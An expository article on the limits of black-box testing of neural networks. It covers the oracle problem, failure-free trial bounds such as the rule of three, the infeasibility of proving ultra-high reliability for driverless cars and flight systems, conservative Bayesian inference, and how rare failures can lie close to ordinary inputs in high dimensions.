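# Black-Box Validation of Neural Networks: What Field Trials Cannot Test and the Failure Risk That Remains

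## What black-box validation is and how much it leaves untested

In black-box validation, a tester judges whether a system is fit for use by giving it inputs and checking the outputs, without reasoning about what goes on inside. Most trained neural networks reach users on the basis of such tests, whether they read handwriting, steer cars or answer questions. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a network could receive, so most of its behaviour stays unobserved until people already rely on it.

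A trained neural network is a function, a fixed rule that turns a list of numbers into an output. For example, a network that recognises handwritten digits takes in a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels as 784 whole numbers, one per pixel, each from 0 for black to 255 for white. The network multiplies these numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats the process over several layers. It outputs ten scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is its answer. A training procedure set the weights by adjusting them little by little until the answers fitted a large collection of labelled examples. The network's input space is the set of all possible input pictures, and the dimensionality of that space is the number of values in one input, here 784.

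### The basic terms

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Large neural networks meet the second condition, even though their developers can usually inspect every weight. Engineers have proved properties of small networks by analysing the weights, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for this, so engineers have to rely on black-box validation.

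Validation means gathering evidence that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. It differs from verification, which checks a system against the specification its builders worked from. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a standard on AI testing, makes clear that validation requires knowledge of the particular use and its context. The word can be confusing because machine-learning practitioners also call the examples they use to tune a network while building it "validation data".

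In a field trial, people observe a system operating in real conditions for a period in order to judge it. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, defines a similar term, "testing in real-world conditions", as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Residual risk is the probability and severity of the failures that remain possible after all the testing.

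A failure is an output that breaks the requirements, such as a 7 read as a 1, or a steering command that drives a car into a pedestrian. The number of failures users encounter depends on both the network and the inputs it receives. The operating distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use.

### Counting the inputs

Each of the 784 pixels can take any of 256 values independently of the others, so there are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible pictures. A billion tests would cover about one in 10^1879 of them. Language models have even more possible inputs. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, forms.

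These figures are correct but prove little, because nearly all the inputs they count are irrelevant to real use. Nearly all of the 10^1888 pictures look like television static, which no bank or post office will scan, and nearly all of the 10^5000 prompts are gibberish. The inputs that matter are those likely under the operating distribution. They are a tiny fraction of the total, and a tester can draw from them by sampling real use, but there are still far too many to list.

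The number of possible inputs also doesn't measure how hard a function is to test. A program that takes the same 28-by-28 picture and reports only whether the top left pixel is brighter than 128 has the same 10^1888 possible inputs. But someone who has read its single line of code can test it adequately with two pictures, one with 128 in that corner and one with 129.

### What ordinary software gives the tester

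Programmers faced the problem of having too many inputs to test long before neural networks were in wide use. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so every one had to be right. Dijkstra wrote that as long as the multiplier is a black box, one can only do "testing by sampling", which may leave whole classes of critical multiplications untried. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, a remark programmers still quote.

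Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the obvious counterexample, a function with few enough inputs to test them all. Dijkstra's own multiplier is now almost such a case, because all 2^54 multiplications would take about seven months at a billion per second. Faster machines will not make it possible to test 10^1888 inputs.

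Dijkstra's solution was to use the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Software testers often do this by grouping inputs. If a program handles a whole set of inputs alike, one test can stand for all of them. Lecture slides from the University of Washington use the term "revealing subdomain" for a set in which either every input triggers a given error or none does. Their example is a faulty function for the absolute value of an integer. It should flip the sign of every number below 0, but the programmer has written "below −2", so −1 and −2 come back unchanged. A tester with only the specification would split the integers at zero, try perhaps −50 and 7, and get two correct answers. A tester who also reads the code finds a second boundary at −2. The two boundaries divide the integers into three groups (−3 and below, −2 and −1, and 0 and above), and one test from each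 is enough to expose the error. In a program of any size, the tester has to guess at the groups and sometimes guesses wrong, but the code and the specification provide some basis for the guess.

A trained network gives much less. The code of a simple digit reader like the one above is a short routine of multiplications and additions, and every picture goes through all of it. A single picture therefore meets a standard target of ordinary testing, which is to run every line of code at least once. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are not labelled with rules such as "a seven may have a bar through it". Researchers have proposed substitutes, known as coverage criteria, some of which record which of the network's internal units the tests have activated. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) presents such criteria as a guide to choosing test inputs and deciding when to stop,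 and they may well help with that. But two pictures can activate the same units and get different answers, one right and one wrong, so one cannot stand in for the other in the way that −50 stands in for −51.

Testing a system's components separately does not help much either. Engineers usually test each component of a large program and then the connections between components. NIST warns that this is often difficult with AI systems because their parts interact in ways that make them hard to separate. It also warns that the number of situations one might want to evaluate grows combinatorially, while time and money are limited.

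The specification is often missing too. The absolute value function can be specified in one line, but nobody has written down, for every possible picture, whether it shows a seven. That is a large part of why people train a network for the task.

### The oracle problem

A tester needs a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Software engineers call this an oracle, and they call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automatic oracle, a human has to decide whether the observed behaviour is correct. This was hardly a problem for Dijkstra's multiplier, because its outputs could be checked by multiplying the numbers another way.

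The problem is close to unavoidable with a neural network. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses O(x) for the correct output for an input x, and a test fails when the network's answer differs from O(x). But a tester with direct access to O would not have needed to train a network to approximate it.

Human labelling is the simplest remedy, but it is slow. At one second per picture, one person would need about 32 years of nonstop work to label a billion pictures. So testers look for substitutes. One method, in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), passes a new input if the network gives it the same answer as a correctly labelled input close by. The difficulty is then deciding which inputs count as close. Another method is to run several networks built for the same task and treat disagreement as a sign of error. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*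 (2019) reports that this method passed inputs on which all the networks made the same mistake and flagged some correct answers as suspicious. Networks built by the same experts with the same methods are especially likely to share errors.

Barr and colleagues also list metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs instead of whether each output is correct. For example, slightly brightening a picture of a seven shouldn't change how a network classifies it, so a network that classifies it as a one both times passes the test.

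A trained model could also act as the judge. *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024) describes this as promising for ordinary programs, whose step-by-step records a model could learn to read. It also notes that a generic oracle remains an open problem and that a probabilistic judge is imperfect. When the system being tested is itself a neural network, the judge's error rate must also be validated.

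Sometimes experts don't agree on the correct label. Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, gives the example of diseases, which medical science splits, merges and redefines as knowledge grows. In such cases, a high score on labelled examples shows only that the network agrees with whoever supplied the labels, not that it is correct.

The oracle problem is more severe for some judgments than for others. Testers can recognize a collision even when they cannot say what the one correct steering angle was at a given moment. Corso and colleagues therefore define safety properties as the absence of a specified bad event that a tester can observe. The resulting score does not reflect poor decisions that happened to end well.

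### How often it fails, and on which inputs

Suppose the right answers are settled. It is still one thing to know how often a network will fail in use and another to know which inputs make it fail. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, give definitions that connect the two. Collect every input on which the program fails and call the collection the failure set. Let Q(t) be the probability that the input t is the one that turns up in use, so that Q is the operating distribution. The failure probability for one input drawn from real use is then

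p = Σ Q(t), where the sum runs over every input t in the failure set.

A field trial draws inputs from Q, so it estimates p even if nobody can name a single member of the failure set. But very different failure sets can give the same p.

Suppose two digit readers each misread one picture in 10,000. The first reader's errors are scattered across smudged or hurried digits of all sorts. The second misreads every seven with a bar through its stem but reads everything else correctly, and one picture in 10,000 shows a barred seven in the country where the trial is held. In a trial of a million pictures, each would make about a hundred errors, and anyone who looked through the second reader's errors would see the pattern. In a trial of 5,000, each would more likely than not make none, and if neither made any, their results would be identical. If the second reader were then used in a country where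 one picture in 50 shows a barred seven, its failure probability would rise from 0.01% to 2%, even though its weights were unchanged. Such a difference between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use is called a distribution shift.

Something similar can happen to a system that has worked well for years. Keevers cites Google Flu Trends, a statistical model that estimated influenza from people's web searches. It predicted outbreaks accurately for several years, then suddenly got both their timing and intensity wrong. A deviation is a sudden departure from usual behaviour that the tests gave no sign of.

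Frankl and colleagues contrast "operational testing", which samples inputs as they would occur in real use, with "debug testing", which targets inputs the tester suspects will cause failures. Stress tests are debug tests that use harder or more unusual inputs than normal use. In their simplest model, all the failing inputs form one region, which a single repair removes. Debug testing then produces the more reliable program exactly when a debug test is more likely to hit that region than an input drawn from ordinary use. When failures are very rare, only debug testing has much chance of finding them. But it cannot measure how often the program would fail in real use. A stress test may find a hundred failures on inputs that no user would ever submit, or it may find none because the tester suspected the wrong inputs.

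Research on autonomous vehicles and aircraft makes the same distinction. Corso and colleagues separate falsification, the search for any scenario in which the system fails, from estimating the probability of failure, which they consider important for acceptance and certification. Falsification searches tend to converge on a single failure, perhaps the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the search space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

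*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into small cells, estimates how reliably the network answers within each, and weights the cells by how often real use falls in them. In principle, this gives the failure rate in real use. The paper demonstrates the method on simplified case studies, but raw images have too many cells to evaluate one by one. Halving the range of each pixel just once in a 784-pixel image makes 2^784 cells, or about 10^236.

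## What failure-free trials prove about a failure rate

A tester who runs a field trial to estimate the failure probability p often sees no failures. This shows that p is probably small, but not that it is zero. The longer the trial runs without a failure, the smaller p is likely to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A large p makes a long clean run unlikely, so the tester can rule out every p that would have given the clean run a chance of 5% or less:

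(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the inequality holds when p is about 3/n or more. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

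Researchers report tests of current AI systems this way. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a pipeline in which language models turn written descriptions into formal engineering models, with repeated checks and corrections. All 604 test cases ended without an error. The paper puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.5% (3/604), so up to about one case in 200 could still fail. It applies this bound only to cases drawn from the same mixture of four language models.

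If the system fails during the trial, the tester needs a longer trial to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing, at 90% confidence, that a controller trained by trial and error fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 test episodes if none fails, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

Even a low bound on the failure rate can allow many failures when a product is widely used. After 10,000 failure-free trials, the bound is 0.0003. If people use the product 10 million times a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day.

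| Clean trials | Upper bound on p at 95% confidence | Failures a day still possible at 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.0000001 | 1 |

The true number may be far lower than the one in the last column, or even zero, because the bound is only the highest failure rate that the trial did not rule out. The bound also leaves out severity, which is half of residual risk. Two networks could pass the same trial and each misread 3,000 digits a day, but the errors would delay some letters if the digits were on envelopes and might kill people if they were on prescriptions.

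People would use such a product 30 million times in three days. Release therefore produces evidence much faster than any trial, but the users bear the risk, and the evidence counts only if somebody checks the outputs.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Engineers set much stricter targets for systems whose failure could kill many people, such as flight controls. A common target is 10^-9 failures per hour, or one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A single unit would have to run for about 342,000 years, and a thousand units for about 342 years.

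The same arithmetic applies to a target set per run of a program, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out: a bound of 10^-9 takes about three billion failure-free runs. The paper has a shortcut, but a black-box tester can't use it because it requires reasoning about the program's code. An analyst proves that the program is correct on most of its inputs and samples only the rest. If real use reaches the unproved part once in a million runs, the program could fail in one of every 1,000 runs that reach it and still meet the target, so 3,000 failure-free samples from that part would be enough.

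*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes a detailed case against testing. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, set a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. One failure would also be too few for a sound estimate of the failure rate.

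Butler and Finelli then asked whether developers could reach the target by debugging. The failure rate drops each time a programmer removes a bug, and a reliability growth model uses the past drops to predict the rate after the latest repair. In records from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

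Butler and Finelli identify an exception to their argument. If a system receives inputs slowly in real use but a tester can run them quickly, testing takes less time. With one input a day in real use and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.14 million years become 1.3 years. They set this exception aside because flight computers receive ten or more inputs a second, but it applies to some neural networks. A hospital may produce a few scans an hour, while a computer can classify thousands in a minute. Computing time is then no obstacle, but the tester still needs billions of new images that resemble those in real use, and the right answer for each.

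Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an observer who knows nothing about a system's failure rate treats every rate as equally likely, then watches the system run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. So after 10,000 hours without failure, the observer can give only even odds on the next 10,000, and even odds on a billion hours would require observing a billion first.

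They also considered other evidence, including good engineering practice and models that calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts. Combining these with test results raised the reliability that an engineer could demonstrate, but nowhere near enough. They concluded that nobody can show that a system meets a target of 10^-9, though it may well do so.

### How many miles without a death

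*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applies this arithmetic to driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which is how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

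A car as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of passing, by the definition of the test's bound. A car twice as safe would pass about 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74%. So even a developer with a safer car must plan for a possible death during the trial.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it takes about 5 billion miles if the improvement is 20%. The expected number of deaths over that distance is about 54 with human drivers and 43 with the improved car. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of that size, so the trial would detect the improvement only half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. The same chance of detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

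Testing the rate of a more frequent event takes much less driving. It takes 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that a car matches human drivers on injuries, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that it matches them on crashes. Neither result shows that it matches them on fatalities, because a car could crash less often than people do and still kill more often.

Kalra and Paddock considered their figures optimistic because they had treated the human fatality rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. They concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone before the cars go on sale. The fleet of 100 cars they assumed was larger than any they knew of. Robotaxi companies now run much larger fleets, which reduces the years of testing needed but not the miles.

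### Starting with some confidence

The figure of 275 million miles is calculated as if the assessor, the person judging whether the car is safe enough, had no evidence apart from the test drive. In practice, the assessor also knows something about how the engineers built and checked the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include this knowledge in the calculation through their method, conservative Bayesian inference. This method is the main reply to the claim that the task is infeasible.

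In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the failure rates the car might have, and updates it with the test results. The result is the probability that the rate lies below a given bound. The "95% confidence" in the rule of three instead means that if the rate were above the bound, a failure-free trial would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring.

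When a trial contains no failures, a Bayesian estimate of the failure rate depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and nobody has the evidence to justify one complete distribution over another. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two facts about the prior, then takes the worst estimate that any prior consistent with those facts could give.

In the driving example, the trial is meant to show that the car's fatality rate is at most p, the human rate of 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile. The developer aimed for a rate ε 100 times lower, 1.09 × 10^-10. Before road testing, the assessor believes with probability θ that the car meets this goal. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. Zhao and colleagues proved that, if no one dies in the trial, the worst of them puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p.

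It is easy to see why. Of all the cars that meet the goal, the one that barely meets it is the least likely to produce a clean record. Of all the cars that break the claim, the one that barely breaks it is the most likely to. With this pair, a clean record separates good cars from bad ones as poorly as it can. After n clean miles, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

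Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the number of failure-free miles the car needs. It needs 69 million if θ is 90%, 273 million if θ is 50%, and 476 million if θ is 10%. The result for 50% is almost exactly what Kalra and Paddock found at RAND, and the result for 10% is well above their figure.

The saving in miles is real, but the road test contributes little to it. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence only has to reach 95%. That raises the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the 69 million miles slightly more than double them. An assessor who started at 95% would not need to test the car at all. Most of the assurance exists before the test, so this reply to the infeasibility objection is only as strong as the grounds for the initial 90%.

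Zhao and colleagues suggest several ways to gain confidence that a safety subsystem is free of faults. Engineers could give the car a simple subsystem that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings it to a safe stop, and verify it by conventional methods. Assessors could look at how often similar subsystems, verified the same way, later turned out to be free of faults. Failure-free simulation could add to the confidence.

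The safety subsystem seems to me the most promising of these, but it has to detect the network's mistakes. If the network misses a pedestrian, the subsystem must detect the pedestrian itself, and a device simple enough for engineers to verify may not be able to. Confidence from simulation depends on how closely the simulator matches the road.

Assessors cannot yet get the number directly from past experience. To learn what share of cars meet the goal of 1.09 × 10^-10, they would have to measure earlier cars against it, and by the rule of three that takes about 27.5 billion failure-free miles for each design. They can still use a formal procedure to collect expert judgments, as analysts of nuclear accidents have done. Others can then inspect those judgments, but the procedure cannot make up for the missing data. Zhao and colleagues write that finding support for strong enough priors "requires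 investigation".

The method has two further limits. No amount of failure-free driving can support a bound below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. The method also requires far more driving after a failure. One death raises the ordinary requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, but in the formula of Zhao and colleagues, with θ at 90%, it raises the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. This is because, after a death, the worst-case prior gives any car that meets the goal a rate of one death in 10^15 miles, so the death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal.

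The method works much better for modest targets. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim is one in 1,000, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal needs about 830 failure-free miles to support the claim. The rule of three requires 3,000. Experience with earlier systems can also support a prior at this level, since 30,000 failure-free miles are enough to check whether one of them met the goal.

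### A new release

These calculations assume one fixed release, but companies update their software often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested. It adds that data from earlier versions of machine-learning components is probably unusable, because engineers cannot explain the models well enough. On this view, the mileage count restarts with every update.

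Zhao and colleagues offer a way to keep some of the old evidence, based on the assessor's confidence that the new release is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old release has driven its 69 million failure-free miles, and the assessor had 90% prior confidence in it. If the assessor is certain that the new release is no worse, all the old miles carry over and the new release needs none of its own. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million failure-free miles, and at 80%, about 170 million.

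One per cent of doubt adds many test miles because it allows a worst case in which the old release was nearly perfect and the new one is slightly worse than a human driver. In that case, the old miles provide no evidence about the new release, so the evidence has to come from new miles.

The new release needs 170 million miles, while the old one needed only 69 million with no earlier record, because the priors differ. The assessor had 90% prior confidence that the old release met the goal, but has only an indirect and weaker belief about the new one. More miles on the old release can even increase the distance the new one must cover. At 80% confidence, that distance first falls as the old release's failure-free record grows, then rises without limit. A very long failure-free record fits best with a nearly perfect old release, so doubt about whether the new one is as good becomes the main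 factor in the calculation.

To have 99% confidence in a new release, engineers would need evidence that can distinguish a failure rate of 10^-10 per mile from one of 10^-8. They usually rerun old tests and try the release in simulation, but 10,000 clean reruns only bound the failure probability at 0.0003 per test. Retraining adjusts the weights that the network uses for every input, so fixing one error can cause another. Zhao and colleagues point out that a falling failure rate over many updates does not rule out a bad latest update, and that a forecast from the trend would miss this until the next failure.

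A release whose failure rate is at the bound has a 5% chance of passing the trial by luck. If a company puts one such release after another through the trial, the chance that at least one of the first 14 passes is just over 50%. An assessor who sees only the successful trial would think the evidence much stronger than it is.

### The same software in new conditions

Evidence also loses value when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. Its example is a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Bad conditions, such as rain and poor visibility, make up 14% of winter situations and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is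 no more dangerous.

In this example, 1,000 failure-free situations in winter provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer. With 200 failure-free summer situations already on record, the 1,000 winter ones raise the assessor's confidence from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little.

Even this discounted credit depends on knowing which conditions are bad. For example, after 5,000 clean trials in the first country, the digit reader that fails on barred sevens would have an upper bound of 0.06% on its failure rate. In the second country it fails on 2% of pictures, more than 30 times the bound. An assessor who compared the countries by their share of smudged or faint digits might have judged the second one easier.

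### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three depends on four assumptions:

- The trials are independent.
- The system does not change.
- The operating distribution does not change.
- The tester notices every failure.

New releases violate the assumption that the system stays the same, and new conditions violate the assumption that the operating distribution does. The other two assumptions can fail without any visible change.

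The bound on the failure rate assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester finds no errors in 10,000 video frames, but the frames come from 100 car journeys with 100 frames each. If the network tends to get a whole journey right or wrong because the light or the weather stays the same, the tester has in effect run only 100 trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied an assessor who is almost sure that the tests are independent. Besides the failure probability, their model includes the chance that one failure directly follows another. If this chance is higher than the failure probability, failures cluster, with long failure-free stretches between them. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests and the assessor wants 99% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the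 tests are independent, the upper bound on the failure probability is 4.7 × 10^-5. If the assessor gives clustering a 0.35% probability, the worst-case bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

In this model, a very long run without failures can lower an assessor's confidence. The first successes are evidence of a low failure rate, but as they accumulate, it becomes more plausible that the test inputs were unusually easy or that the test is not recording failures. An assessor can avoid this loss of confidence if the system might be completely free of faults, because that would also explain any number of successes without a failure. Salako and Zhao consider that possible for a simple reactor protection system, but not for the software of a driverless car. A few isolated failures can also help, because they show that the trials are not all bound to have the same outcome.

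These are worst cases, and an assessor can rule them out with good evidence that the tests were varied and the checks worked. But that evidence has to come from something other than the failure-free trials.

If the tester notices only a fraction d of the failures, the trial bounds the rate of noticed failures at 3/n, so the true failure rate could be as high as 3/(d × n). A tester who notices half the failures must double the bound, and one who notices a tenth must multiply it by ten. The oracle problem therefore weakens the bound from even a very long trial, and usually nobody knows d.

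Sometimes a system's own action makes it impossible to observe whether that action was needed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either lets a driverless car proceed or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

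Salako and Muhammad mainly study what happens when someone notices a failure but records too little about it. A monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. A coarse log contains only the number of failures, while a detailed one gives the type of each. They apply conservative Bayesian inference to both kinds of log. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets a goal of 1.09 × 10^-10 failures per decision, and wants 95% confidence in a weaker bound.

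The two kinds of log give identical results until a failure occurs. If the first failure comes after about 9 × 10^11 clean decisions, the detailed analysis requires about 10^13 more to restore the assessor's confidence, while the coarse analysis requires about a thousandth as many. If the assessor allows that one type of failure may be impossible for a good monitor, the coarse analysis still requires only a finite number, but no amount of clean operation is enough in the detailed analysis.

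Less information produces more confidence here because a sceptic with the detailed log can argue more strongly that the monitor is bad. Suppose a good monitor would almost never raise a false alarm and would fail, if at all, by missing a danger. One recorded false alarm is then strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An analyst who sees only the word "failure" never considers this possibility, so the analyst's supposed worst case is too optimistic.

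The size of the gap depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The example is invented, and the factor of a thousand comes from assuming that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10^-15. An assessor who could justify a higher minimum would have less reason to treat a single false alarm as damning. When a log doesn't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. With two unlabelled failures, the possible combinations are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

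## What a tested input says about the inputs near it

A field trial with no failures bounds how often a network fails, but users also want to know whether it will handle their own input correctly. That input was probably not in the trial. The usual reason to trust the network anyway is that the tester tried a similar input. This reasoning works only if the network's output changes slowly between the tested input and the new one.

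### A limit on how fast the output changes

A Lipschitz bound makes "slowly" precise. It is a number L such that moving an input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. In symbols, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖

Here f is one of the network's scores, and ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between inputs x and y, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values.

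Suppose the pixel values of the digit reader run from 0 to 1 and L is 2 for each of its ten scores. On a tested picture of a seven, the score for "7" leads the next highest by 0.6. At a distance r from this picture, the leading score can be lower by up to 2r and another score higher by up to 2r, so the lead can shrink by at most 4r. The answer therefore stays "7" for every picture closer than 0.15. Even brightening all 784 pixels by only 0.01 moves the picture farther than that, by √784 × 0.01 = 0.28.

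The bound also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If a small change turns an ambiguous seven into a one, the answer should change too.

A black-box tester cannot establish L, the maximum rate at which the network's output can change as its input changes. Testing two inputs shows the average rate of change between them, so L must be at least that large, but the output may change faster somewhere else. An upper limit has to come from the network's weights. Engineers can calculate one by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the distance between two points, but in a network with many layers the product is usually too large to be useful. Proofs that cover a whole region of inputs can give tighter limits, but they take much more computation.

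### One test in every cell

Suppose the tester somehow knows L and wants a tested input near every possible input. The simplest plan is to scale each input value to run from 0 to 1, divide its range into ten equal parts, and put one test in each cell of side 0.1. A network with n input values has 10^n cells.

With 5 input values, the plan takes 10^5 tests, which a computer running a billion tests a second would finish in a tenth of a millisecond. With 40, it takes 10^40 tests, which would take about 3 × 10^23 years at the same speed. With the 784 pixels of a small image, it takes 10^784 tests.

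The cells also become less useful as the number of input dimensions rises. The distance from the centre of a cell to its corner is 0.05 × √n for n dimensions, which is 0.11 for 5 dimensions and 1.4 for 784. A test that guarantees the answer up to a distance of 0.15 would cover a whole cell in 5 dimensions but only a small part of one in 784.

The Lipschitz bound alone doesn't justify skipping any cell. A score could match the correct function everywhere outside one untested cell and dip by L × 0.05 at that cell's centre without breaking the bound. If the dip is large enough to change the answer, the network passes every test and still fails there. These counts are for the worst case, and a function like the one-line brightness program needs far fewer tests, but only if the tester knows which inputs it depends on.

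### Rare failures close to ordinary inputs

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, shows that in many dimensions even very rare failures can be close to most inputs. This matters for untested regions, whose failures might be of little concern if they were far from anything users submit.

The theorem concerns inputs whose n values each come independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the failure set have probability μ, which is less than one half. Then at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of

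−Φ⁻¹(μ)

of a failure, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is below t. If μ is 10^-6, this distance is 4.75. A typical input in 784 dimensions has length 28, and two typical inputs are about 40 apart. So if a network fails on one input in a million, at least half of all inputs are much closer to a failure than they are to each other, whatever the shape of the failure set.

The theorem states that, among failure sets of the same probability, a half-space stays farthest from the other inputs. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the network could fail whenever its first input value exceeds 4.75, which happens once in a million inputs. Half of all inputs have a first value above 0, and each of these is less than 4.75 from a failure.

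The formula for the distance to a failure does not include the number of dimensions, n, but the length of a typical input grows as √n. Relative to that length, failures are therefore closer in higher dimensions. In 5 dimensions, a typical input has a length of about 2.2, so a failure 4.75 away is not close. Making failures rarer increases this distance only slowly, from 4.75 to 6 at a failure probability of 10^-9.

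Random testing near an input would still be unlikely to find these failures. In the half-space example, only the first of the 784 values matters, and a step of length 4.75 in a random direction typically changes that value by about 0.17, so steps in almost every direction miss the failure even though it is close.

### Experiments with spheres and noise

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested whether trained networks behave this way. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The networks had to tell whether a point in 500-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The correct answer is always known, so there is no oracle problem.

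They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new random points and saw no errors. By the rule of three, that puts its failure probability below about 1.5 × 10^-7. They then ran a directed search, which uses the network's weights to choose which way to move a point to make an error more likely. The search started from random points on the inner sphere, stayed on that sphere, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. The same search found no errors in networks trained on fewer than 100 dimensions, though this does not prove there were none.

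Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose errors can be read off its weights. After a rotation of the axes, it squares each of the 500 input values, multiplies each square by a coefficient, and answers "inner sphere" if the total is below 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network had 325 coefficients outside that range, yet it also passed 20 million random tests. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its failure probability at about 10^-20. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so the wrong coefficients average out, and the network fails only on points that lie mostly along the directions with wrong coefficients.

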